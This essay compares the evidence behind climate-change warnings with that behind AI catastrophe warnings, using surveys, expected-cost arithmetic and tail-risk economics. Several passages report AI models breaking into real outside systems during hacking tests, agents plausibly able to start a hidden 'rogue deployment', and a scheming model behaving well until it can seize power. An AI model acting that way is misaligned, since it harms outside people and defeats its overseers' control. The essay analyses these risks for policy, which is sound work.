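AI systems have taken harmful actions outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had given it internet access on purpose and switched off its safeguards against hacking.

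Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases.

The first rate is 21% and the second is less than one in 100 million, but neither measures how often a model would do harm in ordinary use. The 43 runs were all hacking tests, while most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had no opportunity to do such harm. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its incidents and the British one partly on poor security and partly on the models, which showed "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

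A person with harmful aims can misuse a model that has none. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to make biological weapons did not cover its contractors' conversations for about eleven months until April 2026. This shows how far a safeguard failed, but estimating the probability of an attack would also require knowing how many people would try and how much the model would help them.

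### Losing control

Evidence about loss of control comes mostly from reviews in which experts judge whether safeguards would hold. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Such a deployment would fall far short of taking over a company, let alone the world.

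Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. Anthropic's argument is also a chain of claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that monitoring would probably prevent catastrophic harm from lesser problems.

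METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on what Anthropic had written, so it can't settle how well the safeguards work.

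The review is reassuring because of the models' limited abilities. It resembles an assessment in 1900 that found little danger of global warming because people weren't yet burning much coal. That assessment would have been correct, but it would have been no reason for comfort about a world that burnt far more. A year before the review, METR similarly judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 to be low, partly because that model could do so little. Models have since become much more capable, and Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

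In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the danger that AI will speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. METR again called the catastrophic risk low for the models of July 2026, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

No measurement connects these breaches to a catastrophe. People who estimate its probability sometimes guess the chance of each link and multiply, but the answer depends heavily on how the links are related. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to each of four claims, namely that AI becomes far more capable than people, that it has harmful aims, that people lose control and that the result is a catastrophe. If the claims are independent:

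0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

If each link in the chain is 50% likely, and whatever makes one true makes them all true, then the whole chain is also 50% likely. The correct method is to estimate the probability of each link assuming the earlier ones have happened, which is hard when they haven't. Climate scientists face the same difficulty in estimating harm, but they can measure the relationship between radiative forcing and warming.

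### Predictions of apocalypse

One writer on an online forum concluded from such differences that climate scientists' apocalyptic claims deserve more trust than those of AI researchers, and that climate change should take priority over making AI safe. The writer argued that everyone who predicted the end of the world for a date now past was wrong, so a new prediction needs some feature that sets it apart. In the writer's view, climate scientists meet this standard because they made testable predictions that came true and they expect familiar causes to keep working as they do now, while predictions of AI catastrophe involve a sudden break in history.

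AI researchers, by contrast, have a record of broken promises. A British report in 1973 described widespread disappointment in the field, and Japan spent $850 million on a project that fizzled out in 1992. The writer attributed this record partly to religion, arguing that talk of a coming superintelligence, immortal digital bodies and a transformed world closely resembles Jewish and Christian accounts of the end times.

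A reader objected that the essay judged climate science by its *intermediate predictions*, checkable claims about the early steps of a predicted catastrophe, but judged AI by the catastrophe itself. The reader said that many intermediate predictions have come true in both fields and that no apocalyptic prediction has come true in either. The writer answered that longer fire seasons and melting glaciers already look apocalyptic, whereas AI could show nothing comparable until it was too late.

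The reader's argument is stronger than the essay's. Fires and melting glaciers are serious harms, but they don't show whether warming could end civilisation. The climate scientists cited in the essay predicted worsening and partly irreversible damage, not the end of the world. A story that resembles a religious one can still be true, and some environmental writing also sounds like scripture. The broken promises were mostly about when AI would become capable, and recent forecasters have more often underestimated its progress.

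A successful intermediate prediction supports only the links it tests. Temperature forecasts tested the link between forcing and warming, which any climate catastrophe depends on. Forecasts of AI's test scores tested only capability, so a person could have predicted every score perfectly and still be wrong about whether such systems would act against people.

The stronger evidence for the AI warning is that researchers described some of the misbehaviour before they saw it. Højmark and colleagues cite work from 2019 on models that might behave well in training for the wrong reasons, years before there was a model like o3 to test. This supports the theory, though less than Sawyer's forecast supports climate physics. Sawyer gave a number and a date, so he could easily have been wrong, while a prediction that some models will sometimes chase rewards is hard to disprove.

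### Do the experts agree?

Almost all climate scientists agree that human activity is the main cause of global warming. When Krista Myers and colleagues surveyed 2,780 Earth scientists for a study published in 2021, 91% held this view. Among the 153 whose climate expertise the researchers could confirm from publications, almost 99% did.

Climate scientists agree less about later links in the causal chain. Masrani cites a 2008 survey in which 84% of climate scientists blamed human activity for climate change, but only 19% thought models did a good job of projecting sea level 50 years ahead. So far, sea-level projections have been more accurate than that response suggested. In 2024 the Guardian asked 380 senior IPCC authors how hot the world would get, and 77% expected at least 2.5°C of warming. Their answers reflect opinions about what governments will do as well as about physics.

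In the largest survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 of them in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%. Most also thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Davila Montenegro describes the answers as evidence of serious concern and disagreement, not a measured rate of extinction. He adds that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, found wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

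The 99% is the share of climate scientists who accept a claim, while the 5% is the probability that a typical AI researcher gives to extinction, so the two figures don't show that climate scientists are twenty times as sure. If every AI researcher said 5%, the field would have a perfect consensus that extinction was unlikely but possible, but their actual answers vary widely. The agreement among climate scientists also doesn't extend to catastrophe, since nobody asked these Earth scientists how likely warming was to destroy civilisation.

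Averaging the answers of thousands of AI researchers doesn't solve the problem, because an average only cancels out mistakes that people make independently. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers share a bias, because many of them entered the field believing that AI would change the world, and people who believe that can more easily imagine it ending badly. They also note that people who cared about the subject may have been more willing to answer the survey. Researchers could also be biased in the other direction, since few people like to think that their own work is dangerous. Climate scientists have biases too, but they could test their shared beliefs against measured temperatures.

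## When is a warning strong enough to act on before it is confirmed?

Measurements took about forty years to confirm that climate scientists were right about the cause of the warming. Carbon dioxide was building up in the air throughout that time, so waiting for proof made the problem worse. Governments now face the same choice between acting on warnings about AI and waiting for proof, and some researchers think there are only a few years to decide.

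### From warning to confirmation

*Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), a report by President Lyndon Johnson's Science Advisory Committee, estimated that burning fossil fuels would raise atmospheric carbon dioxide by about 25% by 2000. The panel, which included Broecker and Keeling, calculated that this could warm the surface by 0.6 to 4°C, though it thought its method probably overestimated the warming. It wrote that the changes "could be deleterious". The conclusions proposed studying ways to cool the planet, such as scattering reflective particles on the oceans for about $500 million a year, but did not mention burning less fuel.

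The panel hoped for useful computer predictions within two or three years, and Manabe and Wetherald published theirs in 1967. Confirming the prediction took far longer. *On human fingerprints of climate change* (Santer, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) sets the IPCC's statements side by side and shows that their wording became firmer from one report to the next.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1965 | Johnson's advisers warn of possible warming |
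| 1979 | Charney's panel estimates 3°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide |
| 1988 | Hansen testifies to the US Senate |
| 1990 | The IPCC does not expect unequivocal detection for a decade or more |
| 1992 | Governments sign the UN climate convention |
| 1995 | The IPCC finds that the balance of evidence suggests a human influence |
| 2007 | The IPCC calls it very likely that people caused most of the recent warming |
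| 2013 | The IPCC calls it extremely likely that human influence was the main cause |
| 2015 | Governments adopt the Paris Agreement |
| 2021 | The IPCC calls human influence on the warming unequivocal |

Governments began to act on climate change before the warning was confirmed. They adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, three years before the IPCC first attributed any warming to people. The convention states that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. But it set no binding limits on emissions, which kept rising long after the science was settled. Much of the delay in cutting emissions was therefore political, and faster confirmation might not have shortened it by much.

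### Why the evidence took decades

By 1990 the world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C in a century, about as much as the models implied. The IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* of that year still said that natural variability could account for most of it. In *Detection of the Greenhouse Effect in the Observations*, a chapter of the same report, Wigley and Barnett described the difficulty as separating a signal, the warming that greenhouse gases should cause, from the noise of every other change in temperature. The oceans alone could produce a natural trend of up to 0.3°C in a century.

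The thermometer record in 1990 was therefore consistent with very different climate sensitivities, and someone could reasonably have expected either a minor problem or a disaster. If natural factors had roughly cancelled out, the observed warming implied a sensitivity of 1 to 2°C. If they had added to the warming, the sensitivity could be below 1°C, and if they had offset some of it, above 4°C.

Wigley and Barnett estimated how long it would take to be sure that emissions were warming the climate. To be cautious, they allowed that all the warming so far might be natural, and estimated when total warming would reach 1°C. The date ranged from 2002, if emissions grew fast and the climate was sensitive, to 2047, if emissions were strictly controlled and the climate was insensitive. The world passed 1°C in about 2015. As Wigley and Barnett had expected, scientists became confident before then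 by studying the pattern of warming as well as its size.

The date of 2047 implies that governments that act on a warning also postpone the evidence that would justify their action, because cutting emissions weakens the signal. Wigley and Barnett also insisted, correctly, that failure to detect the effect didn't mean the theory was wrong. But people who believe a false theory can say the same, so an unconfirmed warning needs other evidence, which climate scientists had in the physics of infrared radiation.

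Longer records help because a steady trend adds up while random fluctuations partly cancel. If each year's fluctuation were independent, the ratio of signal to noise would grow with the length of the record like this:

signal ÷ noise ∝ (number of years)^1.5

Lengthening the record from 10 years to 32 would multiply the signal-to-noise ratio by 3.2^1.5 ≈ 5.7, enough to turn 0.7 into about 4. *Separating signal and noise in atmospheric temperature changes* (Santer, 2011) found a similar rise in the ratio for lower-atmosphere temperature, from below 1 for 10-year trends to above 3.9 for 32-year trends, and concluded that scientists need at least 17 years of data to identify a human effect. Many ten-year stretches show little warming even in models where greenhouse gases steadily heat the planet.

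Scientists could have detected human influence on the climate sooner by measuring the stratosphere. In *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, Santer, Solomon and colleagues used climate models to estimate when this influence would have been detectable if people had always had modern instruments. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere in a pattern quite unlike natural changes. They write in Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early* that this cooling would have been identifiable in 1885, whereas warming of the lower atmosphere, where people live, would have emerged only after 1950.

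An early sign of this kind can confirm the cause without showing how bad the harm will be. Wigley and Barnett warned that a climate model could be right about the stratosphere and badly wrong about the air below, because the physics of the stratosphere is much simpler. Similarly, an experiment could show that training teaches AI models to please their graders without showing how much harm that will do.

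### A warning with a three-year deadline

Paul Christiano, who co-invented the method of training AI systems on human feedback, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he opened a lecture series in Toronto that November by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade was for extinction, a narrower outcome.

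Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano also put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He put it near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*). A steady 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years, so reaching 50% would require a risk of about 25% in both the second and third years. That increase fits his view that AI is speeding up, and the 50% estimate also assumes that companies take no proactive steps. He sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI will be able to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

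His evidence includes hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month. In *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, Gibbs (2026) quotes him as saying in his lecture that recent events were roughly what "we might expect to see shortly before something really bad would happen". Such events support his warning only if they would be less likely in a world where AI stays under control. New mathematics would probably appear either way. Break-ins by AI systems that were supposed to stay inside a test are better evidence, because good control should have prevented them.

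How long it takes to detect a trend depends on how fast the signal grows relative to the noise. Three years would be far too short to detect global warming. But METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months, so a change in AI capability can become obvious within a year.

Evidence about whether people will keep control may not build up the way temperature records do. A model that intended to seize power would have reason to behave well until it could succeed, so a longer record of good behaviour would not reveal its intention. Scientists confirmed global warming when most of the possible damage was still to come, but only the takeover itself would fully confirm a takeover. Anyone who wants to prevent one therefore has to act on weaker evidence.

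### Harm that builds up slowly

If Christiano is right about the timing, AI is not a slow risk like climate change. Governments would have to treat it more like the start of an epidemic and make decisions before they have good data. Other researchers think AI could do permanent damage without a sudden takeover, which would make the risk much more like climate change.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) separates "decisive" risks, in which a very powerful system causes an abrupt catastrophe, from "accumulative" ones, in which lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption weaken society until it can no longer absorb a shock it would once have survived. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a different slow process. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.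 If AI takes over more of that work, institutions have less need to consider what people want, and people may lose the influence they would need to reverse the change.

Both processes could continue for decades, and neither requires deliberate hostility from an AI. The slow pace gives researchers more time to collect data, but the data would still be hard to interpret. Wages, public trust and political influence change for many reasons, as temperature does, and economists have no measurement that separates out the effect of AI in the way stratospheric temperatures help separate out the effect of greenhouse gases. Each step in either process might also look acceptable on its own.

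Delay can be harmful even when a risk develops slowly. The IPCC calculated in 1990 that even if all emissions stopped that year, about half of the carbon dioxide people had added would still be in the air in 2100. Waiting is safe when people can undo the damage done in the meantime, which is doubtful for both carbon dioxide and lost political power.

### The cost of being early and the cost of being late

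A government can compare acting now with waiting without knowing exactly how likely the danger is. In an invented example, a precaution costs $10 billion and works completely. If the danger is real and nobody takes the precaution, the damage is $200 billion. If the danger is imaginary, the $10 billion is wasted. With p as the probability that the danger is real, the two choices cost the same when:

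10 = p × 200

p = 10 ÷ 200 = 5%

When a warning has more than a 5% chance of being true, acting on it is cheaper on average, even though 19 out of 20 warnings at 5% would turn out to be false. A run of unnecessary precautions therefore doesn't show that taking them was a mistake.

The government could also wait for researchers to find out whether the danger is real. Suppose that if they confirm it in time, the government takes the precaution late, at a total cost of $30 billion including the damage done meanwhile. If the evidence arrives too late, the damage is the full $200 billion. With q as the chance that a real danger is confirmed in time:

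expected cost of waiting = p × [q × 30 + (1 − q) × 200]

| Chance that evidence comes in time | Cost of waiting if the danger is 10% likely | Acting now is cheaper if the danger is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3 billion | 33% |
| 90% | $4.7 billion | 21% |
| 50% | $11.5 billion | 8.7% |
| 0% | $20 billion | 5% |

If the danger is 10% likely and the evidence is certain to come in time, waiting saves $7 billion compared with acting at once. If the chance of timely evidence falls to 50%, waiting costs $1.5 billion more than acting at once. Two people who agree that the danger is 10% likely can therefore disagree about whether to wait, because they disagree about how likely the evidence is to come in time.

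Climate change doesn't fit neatly into one row of the table. The evidence arrived while governments could still prevent most of the possible warming, but some damage was already permanent, and the IPCC pointed out in 1990 that earlier cuts are more effective if there are critical levels to stay below. Governments could also start with cheap measures and add to them as the evidence improved. A sudden AI takeover would be closer to the bottom row, and gradual disempowerment could belong in any row.

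The calculation also shows when a disagreement about probabilities matters. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A precaution that removed the whole risk would be worth taking at 3% if extinction were more than about 33 times as bad as paying for the precaution, and at 0.38% if it were more than about 263 times as bad. Nearly anyone would say that extinction is more than 263 times as bad as spending a billion dollars. The two groups should therefore agree on cheap precautions and disagree only on very expensive ones. In practice no precaution removes the whole risk, and one that removed a tenth of it would be worth taking only at a tenth of the price.

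People already act on small probabilities when they buy insurance. The IPCC calls an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its probability is below 5%. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that most of the risks people insure against, such as a car crash in a given year, fall below that threshold. People still pay premiums that are usually higher than the average loss, because a large loss would hurt them more than many small payments.

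### Can the worst cases outweigh everything else?

The example had one possible disaster of a known size. Real dangers vary in how bad they could be, and the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the worst outcomes may dominate the calculation. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) used 22 studies of climate sensitivity, reviewed by the IPCC in 2007, to estimate a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would bring more than 7°C of warming. After allowing for methane and carbon dioxide escaping from warming soils, he put the chance of warming eventually exceeding 10°C at about 5%, and of exceeding 20°C at about 1%. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

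His main argument doesn't depend on those numbers. We learn a lot from observations about common outcomes but very little about extreme ones, because those hardly ever happen. Uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary therefore makes the extremes more probable than they would otherwise seem. Statisticians call a distribution *fat-tailed* when the probability falls only slowly as outcomes get more extreme.

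Whether the extremes dominate depends on how fast they become rarer compared with how fast they become worse. Suppose a series of disasters would cut people's incomes to a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Under a common assumption in economics, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose income has halved. If each disaster is ten times rarer than the one before, it has 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 times the weight in the calculation, and the total approaches a finite limit. If each is only three times rarer, it has 4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 times the weight, so each worse disaster matters more than the last and the total grows without limit.

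Weitzman called his version of this result the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it implies that people should give up almost everything to reduce the risk slightly. Weitzman didn't take it literally. He avoided the infinity by putting a very large but finite value on the survival of civilisation, but then how much people should give up depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows. He concluded that economists should not treat a probability as zero just because it is small and imprecise.

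In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) replied that Weitzman's theorem needs very strong assumptions. If the end of all consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even when the odds of a hit are one in a number with a million zeros, which nobody would accept. Nordhaus also noted that Weitzman's model includes no policies. If no policy can prevent the worst outcome, how bad it is gives us no reason to prefer one policy to another.

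Nordhaus also thought that evidence could limit the extremes. Antarctic ice records how temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together over the past 400,000 years. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, an estimate from this record of how much warming the gas causes is too high, so it can serve as an upper limit. Nordhaus put that limit at about 12°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which he admitted was uncomfortably high. He also found that Weitzman was wrong to average the upper limits of the 22 studies, because independent studies together give a more precise answer than any one of them. In Nordhaus's example of one small sample and one very large one, averaging makes the upper limit about 18 times too high.

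He then looked at economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Incomes fell by more than half in about 1% of cases. His estimates imply that each further halving of income made a disaster about 19 times rarer, which more than offsets a fourfold rise in the value of a dollar. For the very worst disasters, though, the figure is only about five, and with a modest statistical error it could be as low as three, in which case the dismal theorem would apply again. There are few such disasters in the data, and the most extreme all come from Liberia. Disasters in single countries are also weak evidence about one that strikes everywhere at once.

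Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun" but that extreme outcomes still needed careful attention. The published version, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011), added that there is no universal rule for when to rely on cost-benefit analysis. Both economists thought that ignoring the extremes was a mistake, so they disagreed less than their argument suggests. The evidence on climate sensitivity has since moved towards Nordhaus's view, because the IPCC's narrower range makes a value of 7°C less likely.

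Both men also mentioned AI. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen nightmares, but felt that climate change was much more critical, a judgment he said rested on little more than raw intuition. Nordhaus included "robotic enslavement" among the more exotic possibilities. There is no past record, like the one in ice cores, that can put an upper limit on what AI might do. The worst outcome is still limited, because the death toll can't exceed the whole population. Unless someone counts extinction as infinitely bad, it is a very large loss with a small and disputed probability, so the balance-point calculation still applies.

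Weitzman's argument also does not automatically support any particular remedy. He asked how the worst cases of climate change compare with those of proposed solutions such as nuclear power, a problem that Beard and Kemp call response risk.

### Do unreliable probabilities favour restraint?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can justify a probability of extinction by AI, and they conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such an estimate. They want policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restrictions are likely to increase existential risk.

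Aryeh Englander objected in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published their essay. He was willing to accept that the forecasts are unreliable and that there are no really good reference classes. But he asked whether, if nobody can estimate the risk, anybody can confidently say that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. He did not claim that this proves restrictions are right, and said it was also unclear that the opposite policy was correct. He agreed that policies should do good even if the risk is negligible, and suggested that they should also do good if the risk is high.

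Englander is right that ignorance doesn't favour either side. Allowing development to continue is also a choice, and unreliable estimates alone don't make it the default. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government needs a better reason to forbid something than to allow it, which is a reasonable principle for protecting people's freedom but not a conclusion about risk.

Their requirement that a policy do good even if the risk is negligible is also too strict. Fire insurance fails it, because insuring a house does no good if the risk of fire is negligible. Englander's requirement is too weak by itself, because a complete ban on AI might meet it and still be a terrible idea if the risk is low. Only a few policies would meet both requirements, such as protecting AI models from theft, and these might not be enough if the danger is great.

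A government can choose without a reliable probability if it has reason to think that the probability is above or below the balance point. If a precaution is worthwhile at anything over 0.1%, it is worthwhile under estimates of 0.38%, 3% and 10%, and their disagreement hardly matters. If the balance point is 2%, the estimates fall on both sides of it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is a serious one. Unreliable estimates are therefore a better argument against burdensome restrictions than against light ones.

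Christiano's own proposal falls in between. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly six to twelve. According to Constantin, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to extract most of their work on algorithms. If the companies later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their methods and overtake them. Better security would be useful even if AI never tried to take over, but the pause would delay any benefits from improved systems. Christiano admits that few people share his view.

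A pause could also give researchers time to find out how serious the danger is. In the invented example, where the danger is 10% likely and the chance of timely evidence is 50%, the best choice is to act now for $10 billion. If a pause raised the chance of timely evidence to 90%, waiting would cost $4.7 billion on average, so the pause would be worthwhile if it cost less than $5.3 billion.
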